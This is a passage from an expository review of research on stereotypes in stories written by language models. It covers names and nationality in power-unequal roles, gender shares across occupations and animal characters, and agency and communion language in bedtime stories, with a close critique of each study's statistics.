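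The choice of measure even reverses one result. When the researchers divided each name fractionally among racial groups, Asian women were more often the star student (0.45). When they gave more weight to distinctively Asian names, the median ratio for Asian women in GPT-4's school stories was 172.6. The figures differ partly because the first combines five models and the second covers only GPT-4. But the researchers acknowledge that common English names dominate the fractional count. Each successful character named Sarah, for example, adds a small fraction to the Asian total, so the count may be a poor measure of how the models treat characters whom readers would take to be Asian.

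The direction of the results is more convincing than their size. The researchers calculated the median ratio separately for men and women in four minority groups, for each model and each setting. Minority characters were more often subordinate in 104 of these 120 cases, while White characters were more often subordinate in one of their 30 cases. Several cases depend heavily on one or two names, but a single name could not produce the overall pattern. The study includes no stories by people, so it can't show whether human authors would cast the roles differently.

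### The word "American"

The prompts name no race, but they all contain the word "American". In the neutral prompts about relationships, both characters are American. In the unequal versions, an American pays for, instructs or teaches someone whose nationality isn't given, which a model could treat as a hint that the other person is a foreigner.

The counts fit that explanation. Juan appeared four times in the 100,000 stories about two Americans on equal terms, and 965 times as the weaker character when only the stronger one was American. The researchers attribute such increases to the difference in power, but the prompts changed both the power relation and the nationality label at the same time.

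Nguyen and colleagues examined nationality in the same 500,000 stories. They trained a model to find characters linked to a country other than the United States and to ignore phrases that don't indicate a character's nationality, such as "Mexican food" and "Michael Jordan". In the stories with unequal roles, the model found 8,919 such references to the weaker character and 145 to the stronger one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1.

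The prompts partly account for this ratio. They made the stronger character American, so a model could make that character foreign only by adding a second identity, such as "an American cook of Mexican heritage". It could give the weaker character any nationality. Nguyen and colleagues also describe these characters as immigrants, but some are patients in their own countries. In one story, an American cardiologist saves a girl's life at a clinic in rural Guatemala.

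The differences between countries are harder to explain by the wording of the prompts. The researchers calculated how each country's characters were spread among the 150 roles in the 100 prompts. They grouped countries with similar patterns and measured the variety of roles in each group with entropy, which is low when a few roles dominate and would be 7.23 if all 150 were equally common.

| Some of the countries in the group | Most common role | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common roles |
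|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | new employee of a software developer (59.3%) | 2.75 | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya, Nigeria, Syria | doctor's patient (57.5%) | 2.90 | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | nurse's patient (50.5%) | 2.97 | 8 |
| France, Germany, Japan, Brazil | friend who learns a life skill (19.5%) | 4.27 | 19 |
| Mexico, China, South Korea, Venezuela | struggling language student (17.7%) | 4.66 | 25 |

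The last column, 2 to the power of the entropy, shows how much narrower the top three groups are. An Indian character in these stories is usually a new colleague who needs guidance, and a Haitian one is usually ill. French characters also tend to be subordinate and make up 12.4 percent of the foreign characters in weaker roles, second only to Mexicans, but they are mostly friends or partners of the American. No character with an African nationality has a stronger role. Italians make up 42 percent of the foreign references in stronger roles, nearly always because they are teaching someone to cook.

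### Replacing "American" with 195 countries

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the models would favour whichever nationality the prompt gave the stronger character. They took the 50 prompts with unequal roles and replaced "American" with "from Iran", "from Canada" and so on for 195 countries. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 30 stories for each combination, or 292,500 in total.

Only 172 of the 292,500 stories gave a character a nationality other than the one in the prompt. That character was the subordinate in all 172, but this was almost inevitable because the prompt had again fixed the nationality of the stronger character. The differences between countries are more informative. Stories about someone from the United States made up 21 of the 172, but only 1,500 of the full set. The model therefore added a foreign subordinate to 1.4 percent of the American stories and to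 about 0.05 percent of the rest. The Netherlands had the next highest count, with six.

The model's tendency to give the hero a foreign dependant seems to be specific to stories about Americans, since it rarely added foreigners to Iranian or Canadian stories. It would have added them there too if it were simply giving the weaker character a different nationality from the one in the prompt. The cause could be a stereotype of Americans as rescuers, the large number of immigrants in the United States, or both.

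The researchers also conclude that the change of model had little to do with the drop in foreign subordinates. They compare GPT-4.1 Nano's rate of 1.4 percent for American stories with the older models' 1.8 percent. But the 1.8 percent comes from dividing the 8,919 references by all 500,000 stories, only half of which had a subordinate character. Dividing by that half gives about 3.6 percent, more than twice GPT-4.1 Nano's rate. Either the newer model or the change from "American" to "from the United States" could explain the difference.

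The stories about people from other countries contained a different kind of stereotype. Nguyen and colleagues compared phrases in stories about 135 mostly poorer countries, which they call the Global Majority, with phrases in stories about all other countries. "Mango tree", "bustling market" and "eyes sparkling" were typical of the Global Majority stories, while "final exam" and "clear explanations" were typical of the others. In one story, Amira, a Libyan woman, sells her family's olive grove to pay for her friend's medical studies abroad. She has the stronger role and her decision drives the plot, so the objection to this story would be that it shows Libya only as a place to flee.

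Neither experiment removed nationality from the prompt altogether. Researchers could separate the effects of power and nationality by giving both characters the same nationality label or none, and then testing prompts in which only the struggling student is American.

### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the full 2023 design on the leading models of 2026. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Nano modified versions of half the prompts, but they analysed nationality rather than names and published no ratios for race or gender. Their data could provide a first check, because 450 of the 1,500 stories about people from the United States are about a star student and a struggling one. If GPT-4.1 Nano chose names as the older models did, Maria would be the struggling student in about 80 of those 450 stories.

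In the closest large study, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 open-ended stories by 23 models in ten languages. They found that harmful stereotypes persisted and usually varied with the language of the prompt, with more bias against groups that are prominent targets in the local culture. This suggests that the American results may not carry over to other languages, even for the same model. But the study used a different test and doesn't show whether newer models still give Juan the weaker role.

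Two smaller pieces of evidence concern gender. *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, given 112 story prompts, gave men plans and ambitions and gave women emotions and caregiving. The sample is small, and the pattern concerns what characters do rather than who fills a fixed role. *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026) reports that six leading models included almost no female characters in children's stories about animals. A subordination ratio could easily miss this, because it compares a group's shares of two roles and can equal 1 even if the group hardly appears in either.

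## More women in the text, described in the same terms, from 2025

Female animals are nearly absent, but in chat models' stories about doctors or software engineers, women now often outnumber men. Many researchers suspect that alignment training caused this. If so, training may have changed who appears in a text, how the text describes them, or both. For example, a model could make every surgeon a woman and still praise her mainly for her bedside manner.

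### Who gets the job

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, examined both the gender of the people that models wrote about and how the models described them. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and short biographies of people in 63 occupations, including plumber and nutritionist. Some prompts named only the occupation, while others asked for a woman, a man or a non-binary person in that job. A program inferred each person's gender from pronouns and titles such as "Ms." It made almost no mistakes when the prompt had stated the gender, but when the prompt hadn't, it left nearly a fifth of GPT-3.5's texts unclassified.

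When the prompt named no gender, women outnumbered men on average in all three models' texts, and in most occupations their share was higher than in the American workforce. The pattern was stronger in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 than in GPT-3.5. It held for many jobs that men dominate, but not for manual ones such as plumber and carpenter. In jobs that women already dominate, their share was even higher in the texts. Unless asked, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 produced no non-binary people, and GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of the 63 occupations.

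The paper overstates the precision of these shares. It reports standard errors below 0.3 percentage points, but with 200 texts per occupation the standard error can reach about 3.5 points. The published figures match a calculation that divides by 200 instead of its square root. The difference matters for a close result in one occupation, but not for the overall pattern.

Earlier work had found a similar split between kinds of job. *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (Spillner, 2024) found that almost all characters in typically female occupations in ChatGPT's stories were women, far more than human bias would predict. Doctors were also women, but blue-collar characters were still mostly men. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) reports much the same for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Men make up 80 percent of American software engineers and 61 percent of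 lawyers, but only 1 percent of each in Gemini's stories. Butchers, farmers and firefighters were nearly all men.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to begin a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Judging by the characters' names, women typically made up between 65 and just over 80 percent of a model's protagonists. Women were at least 80 percent of the protagonists in 35 occupations, and men were at least 80 percent in five.

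The order of the occupations changed much less. Chen and colleagues ranked them by the share of men in each model's stories and compared this ranking with two others, one based on the share of men in the workforce and one on a 2003 study in which people rated how masculine each job was. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the proportion of occupation pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the proportion in opposite orders. For GPT-4o mini, tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.59 with the workforce. Ignoring ties, the model's order matched the ratings on about 84 percent of pairs and the workforce on about 80 percent.

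All ten models came closer to the ratings, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes more than labour statistics. But the margin is small, and the official data combine some occupations, such as writer and author, which makes the ranking based on them less exact. The evidence is stronger that a model can include more women in almost every occupation and still rank jobs from most feminine to most masculine much as people do.

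### One gender per occupation

For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 gave the same gender to 99 percent of workers and Gemini to 89 percent.

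The models usually matched the majority gender in the real workforce. They reversed it in 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, and in 20 of those they made women the majority. In the United States, 23 percent of chefs are women, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85 percent of software developers women, compared with 20 percent in the workforce. Truck drivers, electricians and construction workers were more often men than in reality.

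The audit's estimates of the average shift are harder to use. In a regression that pools the models, women are 6.1 percentage points below their workforce share in a typical occupation. In separate regressions, women are 7 to 11 points above their workforce share for three of the models and about 8 points below it for Gemini, the model with the most reversals. The counts of reversals do not depend on these regressions.

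In the results for race, groups that appeared more often did not always appear in better roles. On average, the profiles overstated the share of Hispanic workers by 17 percentage points and of Asian workers by 12, and understated the share of White workers by 31 and of Black workers by 9. Gemini made 99.9 percent of housekeepers and 96 percent of cooks Hispanic. Mistral made nearly all biologists Asian. Black workers were almost absent from many occupations but still appeared in a few, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's profiles.

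Some prompts do not produce a female majority. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) collected 360 ChatGPT stories, apparently from GPT-3.5, about nine professions in four countries, and 172 of the protagonists were women. Men made up 67.5 percent of the doctors, which conflicts with Spillner's result. Country also seemed to matter. Six of ten civil engineers were women in stories set in Germany and none of ten in stories set in India, though these are small samples. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that models strongly favoured male characters when the prompt specified no character traits. The surplus of women is therefore best documented for prompts that name an occupation, especially a professional one.

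### Finding the words that differ

Mickel and colleagues looked for words that distinguish texts about women from texts about men within each occupation. They adapted the log-odds method from *Marked Personas*. The original method adds background word counts to each group's own counts, and it sometimes flags words like "the", partly because the groups have different amounts of text. In the following invented example, "the" makes up 6 percent of both groups' words, but there is twice as much text about women.

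| | Texts about women | Texts about men |
|---|---|---|
| Original count of "the" | 6,000 in 100,000 (6.0%) | 3,000 in 50,000 (6.0%) |
| With the same background added to both | 8,000 in 150,000 (5.3%) | 5,000 in 100,000 (5.0%) |
| With the background scaled to each group | 8,000 in 150,000 (5.3%) | 4,000 in 75,000 (5.3%) |

The background has 50,000 words, of which 2,000 are "the". Adding all of it to both groups pulls the rate of "the" towards the background's 4 percent, and the smaller group's rate moves further. The z-score rises to 3.8, above the threshold of 1.96, so "the" is counted as a women's word. Mickel and colleagues' calibrated marked words method scales the background by how often common words appear in each group's texts. In the example, men's texts get half as much background and the z-score falls to 0. Mickel and colleagues also built the background mainly from ordinary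 English and partly from the models' own texts.

### Comparing unrequested women with requested ones

A list of distinguishing words does not show whether a model reverts to its usual way of writing about women. The subset representational bias score tests this by comparing texts from prompts that named no gender with texts from prompts that did. It works in four steps:

1. Collect the distinguishing words for women and for men from each kind of prompt, and remove the pronouns.
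2. Take each word for women whom the model chose to write about, and find the closest word among those for women whom the prompt requested. Distance is 1 minus the cosine of the two words' embeddings.
3. Average these distances, and do the same with the words for requested men.
4. Subtract the average distance to the men's words from the average distance to the women's words.

A negative score means the wording is closer to the model's descriptions of women it was asked to write about, and a positive score means it is closer to its descriptions of men it was asked to write about. The same steps give a score for the men the model chose to write about. The words below come from GPT-4o-mini's texts about engineers, but the distances are invented.

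| Word when the prompt named no gender | Distance to closest word for requested women | Distance to closest word for requested men |
|---|---|---|
| "empowered" (women) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| "young" (women) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "startup" (men) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "technical" (men) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The women's score is 0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15, and the men's is 0.80 − 0.45 = +0.35. If the model described women and men the same way, the two scores would be equal.

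The women's and men's scores differed significantly for all three models, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. GPT-3.5's biographies of women surgeons used much the same distinctive vocabulary whether or not the prompt specified that the surgeon was a woman. The stereotypes in earlier persona studies therefore cannot come only from prompts that draw attention to gender.

The test required at least 10 percent of the texts about an occupation to be about each gender, so it covered fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations for each model. This excluded the occupations with the most uneven gender splits, such as doctors in Llama 3.1's texts, who were all of one gender.

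Mickel and colleagues also report that gendered wording became stronger from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini. On average, women's scores moved further towards requested women and men's further towards requested men. The evidence for this is much weaker, with p-values of 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men, neither of which would remain significant after a simple correction for running two tests. The number of occupations that met the 10 percent requirement also differed between the models. The results better support the conclusion that the newer model showed no improvement than the conclusion that it was worse.

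### Different words without less agency

The score measures gendered wording in general. Agency is only one part of that, and the score doesn't treat agentic words differently from others. If a model mentioned a yoga class for every female executive and a basketball team for every male one, the score could show a large difference even if they all ran their companies in the same way.

When GPT-4o-mini wrote about software engineers, across prompts with and without a stated gender, the words that distinguished women included "supportive" and "empathetic", but also "pioneering", "founded" and "leadership". The words that distinguished men included "gaming", "cycling" and "code". The women might well score higher than the men on a count of agentic words.

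The engineers differ more clearly in what they act on. The words used about the men often concern making software, such as "programming", "developers" and "projects". Those used about the women include "algorithms" and "research", but many concern women's place in the profession, such as "diversity", "underrepresented" and "mentorship". This resembles the stories about Black women in which the heroines act forcefully but mostly in response to race. Mickel and colleagues argue that large numbers of such texts make advocacy look like women's responsibility.

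To look for patterns across occupations, the researchers grouped words with similar meanings into 1,500 clusters. They kept the 30 that were at least 50 percent more common for one gender and appeared in at least three occupations for every model. Most were typical of women, including clusters around "empathy", "advocate", "inspire" and "awards". A cluster around "basketball" was typical of men. The clusters also include the words "woman" and "female" but no equivalent words for men, so the models more often mentioned that someone was a woman, even when not asked about gender.

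An earlier version of the paper, which used categories chosen by hand, found that words about appearance, care and resilience were more typical of women, as expected. The one reversal was that words about family were more typical of men. Mickel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tried to counter the old association between women and family life. Words about excellence and doctorates were also more typical of women. The researchers see this as reinforcing the idea that success depends only on individual effort. That objection may be fair, but these words are not evidence that the women lack agency.

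One of GPT-3.5's biographies praises its subject for both agency and communion. The prompt specified only a surgeon, and the model invented Dr. Sarah Williams. She is the main actor in the biography, where she pioneers surgical techniques and wins awards. She also has a "compassionate bedside manner" and is a devoted mentor.

Van der Linden and colleagues also asked the models for each worker's salary, and the answers are another hint that the gap does not extend to everything. In the occupations where they could compare the sexes, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women. Three of the models gave men and women the same median salary, and Gemini's gap was $750. The models seem to have set pay by job rather than gender, though the comparison covered only 11 to 24 occupations per model.

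### Talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) studied characters with no human job. They gave six models the start of a story in which an animal (a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. The prompt gave no clue to the animal's gender. The models completed the story in up to three sentences, and the researchers used a program to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

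Of the 23,800 stories, 2.2 percent had a feminine animal and 40.6 percent a masculine one. The rest used "it", another neutral pronoun or only the animal's name. The table shows the results by model.

| Model | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
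| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.1's stories had more masculine characters than those of its predecessor, GPT-4o, and slightly fewer feminine ones, so newer models are not always more balanced. More than half of the feminine characters were cats, including all nine of Mistral's. Only eight of the 3,400 bears were feminine. Changing the setting or the amount of randomness in the output made little difference to the totals.

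For a human baseline, the researchers used 1,327 responses to an almost identical prompt from readers of *The Pudding*, an online publication. These people made 13.4 percent of the animals feminine and 39.8 percent masculine. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine character. But the survey used only the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories:

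| River stories | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Six models | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |

On this comparison, the models were about one-fifth as likely as people to write a feminine animal. They also wrote fewer masculine ones, so more of their animals had no gender. Among animals with a gender, 25 percent were feminine in people's stories and 8 percent in the models'. The readers were not a random sample of the public, but they provide at least a rough check.

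These results concern who appears, not what the animals do. Studies of children's stories about people, including bedtime stories, examine characters' roles more directly.

### Why a correction for people may miss animals

Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers have worked on gender balance in stories about people in different occupations, which have received much more criticism, but not in stories about talking animals. This would fit the way alignment training works. If raters reward stories with a female engineer, the model may learn to use "she" after "engineer" without learning to balance genders in general, and that would not change a story about a bear with no job title.

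English also makes gender easier to avoid in stories about animals, because a writer can call a bear "it" but would not normally call an engineer that. In an interview with ScienceAlert, Walsh proposed that companies use neutral wording to avoid bias when a character's gender is ambiguous. A model trained to do this could then write "it" for many animals and gender the rest as it did before.

The older habit may also be stronger for animals. Finkley and colleagues cite research showing that girls and women became more common among the human characters in children's books during the twentieth century, while the proportion of female animals did not rise. Models trained on these books would have more examples of human heroines than of animal ones. This explanation doesn't require any correction by developers, and the experiment cannot separate it from the others. The experiment also had no matching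 stories about people, so it does not show how the six models would have cast a human in the same scene.

### What would show that alignment was responsible

Chen and colleagues attribute the rise in female characters partly to alignment training. They tested this by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, which came out before such training became common. 82 percent of GPT-2 XL's stories had a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text, so the comparison does not show that alignment caused the change.

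The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini has the same weakness. Mickel and colleagues suspect that OpenAI tried to correct gender bias, but say they cannot confirm it because the company has not disclosed enough about how it trained GPT-4o-mini. If OpenAI tried only to increase the number of women, it would have had no particular reason to change how the model described them. That would explain the results well, but it is a guess.

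The gender imbalance could also be partly accidental. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training after the first stage can cause mode collapse, in which a model's answers become much less varied. For example, if a model would originally have made 55 of 100 chemists women, later training that favoured its most likely answer could raise that to 99 without anyone trying to add women. Mode collapse could explain why nearly everyone in an occupation has the same gender, but not why the model was more likely to make a chemist a woman to begin with.

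A better test would give the same prompts to one model before and after alignment. The prompts should be story openings, since a model before alignment only continues text. Researchers could then compare the characters' genders, the words that describe them and who makes the decisions. OLMo 3 would be a good candidate because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released versions from several stages of training. If the earliest version called the bear "he" and the final one called it "it", later training would be the likely cause. A difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 cannot be attributed to alignment in this way, since OpenAI may have changed much else.

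## Bedtime stories for daughters and for sons, from 2025

Parents who ask a chatbot for a bedtime story often say only who it is for, such as "my daughter", and leave the hero, setting and plot to the model. If the model regularly writes different stories for sons, it is relying on assumptions about what suits a girl or a boy.

### What the heroes are like

*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,531 stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. Each prompt gave the parent's role and referred to the child as a daughter, a son or simply a "child". Most prompts also gave the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. Two people listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o did so for the rest. The researchers classified the 2,536 different attributes as physical, emotional, mental, moral or other.

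Stories for daughters contained 55 percent more attributes concerning appearance than stories for sons. These made up only about 13 percent of all attributes, so the difference could be roughly 15 in every 100 attributes for daughters and 10 for sons. The words most associated with daughters included "hair", "gentle" and "imaginative", and those most associated with sons included "adventurous", "hero" and "brave". These associations are weak. The correlation between "adventurous" and stories for sons was 0.06, so the word is almost no help in predicting whether a story is for a son or a daughter.

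None of the five categories measures agency, and a heroine with golden hair can still lead an expedition. The adjectives are only weak evidence of a difference in how active the heroes are.

Culture had a much stronger effect on the stories. "Heritage" had a correlation of 0.48 with stories for Jewish families and 0.38 with those for African-American families, while the top words for white families included "friendly" and "helpful". Of the stories for Middle Eastern parents, 76 percent took place in a desert, while 74 percent of those for white parents took place in a magical setting. As in the persona studies, such stories tie minority characters to their background without necessarily making them passive. For parents from African countries, for example, the top attributes included "wise", "clever" and "decisive".

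### The same request in eight languages

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to Arabic, Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. Three small open models wrote 349,920 stories, and a fourth model listed the adjectives that described each hero. In a check of 800 stories, two annotators found at least partial support in the text for 85.6 percent of the listed traits, although they needed translation tools for the languages they could not read.

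The two larger models, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, used communal adjectives more often in stories for girls in every language. In stories for boys, Llama used more agentic adjectives, especially in Japanese and Spanish, while Qwen used more adjectives about intellect, especially in Arabic and Russian. Llama's typical words were "resourceful" and "adventurous" for boys and "loving" and "gentle" for girls. When the family was Muslim, Llama more often described heroes as "obedient" and "diligent", words closer to subordination than any in the lists for girls.

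Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, showed almost no gender difference. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary rather than to better training, since describing every hero in the same few words leaves little room for stereotypes. The Swahili results deserve little weight because only 49 percent of the stories requested in Swahili passed an automatic check for that language.

### Sixteen models, 35 countries and 12 narrators

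Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues published the largest study in English, *Once Upon a Bias*, in November 2026. They asked 16 models for stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt named a narrator, the country the family descended from and the gender of the child listening. The 12 narrators included parents, grandparents, an aunt, an uncle, a nanny, a teacher and a family doctor. With 35 countries, two genders and five stories per prompt from each model, they planned to collect 67,200 stories. They kept 62,873 after discarding refusals and failed outputs.

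The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Claude families. According to the paper, ten of them date from 2024 and six from 2025, so the results describe somewhat older models than the paper's date suggests.

The researchers counted words from published lists. For agency and communion, they used lists from *The big two dictionaries* (Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2019) that were built for the LIWC program and checked against people's ratings. *Out of the Lab and Into the World*, a study of press profiles of scientists that apparently used the same lists, gives "achievement" and "autonomous" as examples of agentic words and "collaboration" and "altruism" as examples of communal ones. Other lists covered assertiveness, ability, sociability, morality, family and career. The program ignored negated words, so "not brave" did not count as "brave". Unlike verb-based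 scoring, it did not record which character a word described.

### From 0.082 to 8.5 percent

The study's main measure is the log-rate ratio. A category's rate is the number of matching words per 1,000 words of story, and the measure compares the rates for sons and daughters:

log-rate ratio = ln(rate for sons / rate for daughters)

The agency rate was 34.88 for sons and 32.14 for daughters. The ratio is 1.085, and its natural logarithm is 0.082. A logarithm of zero means no difference, and a negative one means the words were more common in stories for daughters. The logarithm puts differences in either direction on the same scale, so a rate twice as high for sons gives +0.69 and a rate half as high gives −0.69.

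This simple comparison could mislead if, for example, a model fond of agentic words had more usable stories for sons than for daughters. The researchers therefore fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in which every combination of model, country and narrator has its own baseline:

ln(expected matches) = ln(number of words) + baseline + θx

Here x is −1 for daughters and +1 for sons. Going from a daughter to a son raises x by 2, so the adjusted log-rate ratio is 2θ. For agency, it was again 0.082, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.075 to 0.089. Undoing the logarithm turns it into a percentage:

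e^0.082 − 1 ≈ 1.085 − 1 = 0.085, or 8.5 percent

The table gives the results for all eight categories.

| Category | Rate for daughters | Rate for sons | Adjusted log-rate ratio | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +0.082 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −0.069 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +0.173 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +0.122 | +13.0% |
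| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −0.156 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +0.017 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −0.037 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +0.753 | +112.4% |

All eight differences were statistically significant, but the career result means little because the career list matched only 320 words in the whole collection.

The percentages make the differences between the stories seem larger than they are. The published totals imply that the average story had about 186 words, including 6.5 agentic words if it was for a son and 6.0 if it was for a daughter. Sociability had the largest difference in word count, about one word per story. A parent would not notice this in a single story. Over a year of nightly stories, a son would hear about 2,400 agentic words and a daughter about 2,200.

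Such a small gap also makes it risky to conclude that bedtime stories are more biased than recent recommendation letters. Mao and colleagues found no significant gap in ChatGPT-5.0's letters, but their 30 pairs were too few to reliably detect a gap this small. The apparent difference between stories and letters may therefore come partly from the number of texts in each study.

### How the models differ

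To compare models, Muthukumarana and colleagues subtracted the communion effect from the agency effect. Across all models, the difference is 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151, so stories for sons had 16.3 percent more agentic words per communal word than stories for daughters. Llama 3.2 1B had too few usable stories for this comparison. The difference was positive for all 15 other models and statistically significant for 14 of them.

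The gap varied widely between models. Mistral 7B had the smallest difference, 0.025, which could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, 0.402, which means its ratio of agentic to communal words was about 49 percent higher for sons than for daughters, compared with about 8 percent for GPT-4.1. Sonnet 4.6 is one of the newest models in the study, so these results don't support the idea that the gap shrinks as models improve.

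A score that combines agentic and communal language can hide which of the two differs between stories for sons and stories for daughters. GPT-4.1 used almost the same amount of agentic language for both (a difference of 0.009) but less communal language for sons (−0.066). Gemma 3 12B used more agentic language for sons (0.096) and almost the same amount of communal language for both (0.002). Measuring agency alone would therefore miss GPT-4.1's gap in communal language. Across five repetitions of the full set of prompts, GPT-4.1 always used less communal language for sons, while the direction of its agency gap varied.

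The frequency of agentic words depended far more on the model than on the child's gender. In stories for daughters, Gemma 3 12B used 45.55 agentic words per 1,000 and GPT-OSS 20B used 16.88. A daughter whose parent uses Gemma would therefore hear many more agentic words than a son whose parent uses GPT-OSS.

Averaged over the models, stories for sons had more agentic and fewer communal words than stories for daughters with every narrator and every country. The agency difference ranged from almost nothing for families from the Philippines (0.004) to about 16 percent for families from Iran (0.152), although individual models reversed the pattern for some countries. The narrator's gender did not significantly affect the gaps in agency and communion, but it did affect the gap in sociability. Sociability was 22 percent lower in stories for sons when the father narrated and 9 percent lower when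 the grandmother did.

### The listener and the hero

All three studies specified the gender of the child who would hear the story, not the hero's gender. The abstract of *Biased Tales* blurs this distinction by reporting what happens when "the protagonist is described as a girl", although its prompts asked for a story for a daughter. A model may well make the hero resemble the daughter, but it could also write about a boy, a fox or a star.

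Without a gender cue, models often favour male characters, as in the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* found that, on average, about 72 percent of the gendered words in GPT-4o's simple children's stories were male. So a story told to a daughter could still have a male hero.

*Biased Tales* and its multilingual successor at least extracted words about the hero, but Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words across the whole story, whichever character they described. In an invented story for a daughter, Tara climbs a mountain alone and repairs the lighthouse at the top, then goes home to a kind grandmother, a loving aunt and a generous neighbour. The story would score high on communion because of the three minor characters, even though Tara is as active as any hero. Likewise, a villain's ambition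 would raise the agency score of a story with a timid hero.

The gap could therefore arise in several ways. Models may write mostly about girls for daughters and describe girls as less assertive. They may write about similar heroes for both but give a daughter's hero more friends and relatives. Or they may choose gentler plots for daughters, whoever the hero is. Researchers could separate these explanations by specifying the gender of both the child and the hero, such as a story for a son about a girl, and scoring the hero's words separately from everyone else's.

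### What readers noticed

Muthukumarana and colleagues also checked whether the word counts matched what people see in the stories. Three annotators compared 50 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story for a daughter and one for a son, written by the same model with the same narrator and country. The annotators judged on a five-point scale which story put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, career and family. Their instructions were to consider the characters' decisions and actions rather than individual words.

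The annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.76 and 0.80 for agency, communion, ability and family, far above the 0.27 for agency in the verb lexicon of 2017. People seem to find it easier to judge which of two stories has the more active characters than how much agency a verb implies out of context. But all three annotators were young Sinhala speakers with a background in engineering, so a more varied group might agree less.

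The readers' judgements often differed from the word counts. The table shows the rank correlation between their scores and the difference in word counts for each pair of stories.

| Dimension | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | 0.672 | 0.466 to 0.813 |
| Agency | 0.249 | includes zero |
| Family | 0.120 | includes zero |
| Ability | 0.044 | includes zero |

The figure for agency is close to the 0.17 that Madera and colleagues found for agentic adjectives in recommendation letters. Counting words captured warmth better than initiative, because a story can convey warmth by calling people kind and loving but mostly shows initiative through the plot. A girl who finds the key, unlocks the gate and frees the dragon drives the story, even if it contains no words like "achievement".

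The 8.5 percent rise is therefore good evidence that the models use more words from the agency list for sons, but not that they give sons more active heroes. The 6.7 percent fall in communion is a better guide to what readers would perceive. Muthukumarana and colleagues accept this limit and interpret their results mainly as differences in language, though they still refer to "greater agency in son-directed stories" in their conclusion.

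The weak correlation does not show that the agency result is wrong, either. The average gap is half a word per story, so chance differences in wording outweigh it in any single pair, and with 50 pairs the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. A crude measure can still give the right average over 60,000 stories if its errors affect sons and daughters equally. A more direct check would be whether the readers found the sons' stories more agentic on average, but the paper reports only how their scores correlated with the counts.

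Replacing the readers with a language model would not have solved the problem. When the researchers gave the same 50 pairs and criteria to GPT Astra-6, a recent OpenAI model, its agreement with the readers was low on the four main dimensions. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

### Swapping the listener inside the model

The researchers also tried to find where in a model the difference arises. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment in the prompt, and the next layer uses these activations. The researchers examined layers 7, 14 and 21 of Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers.

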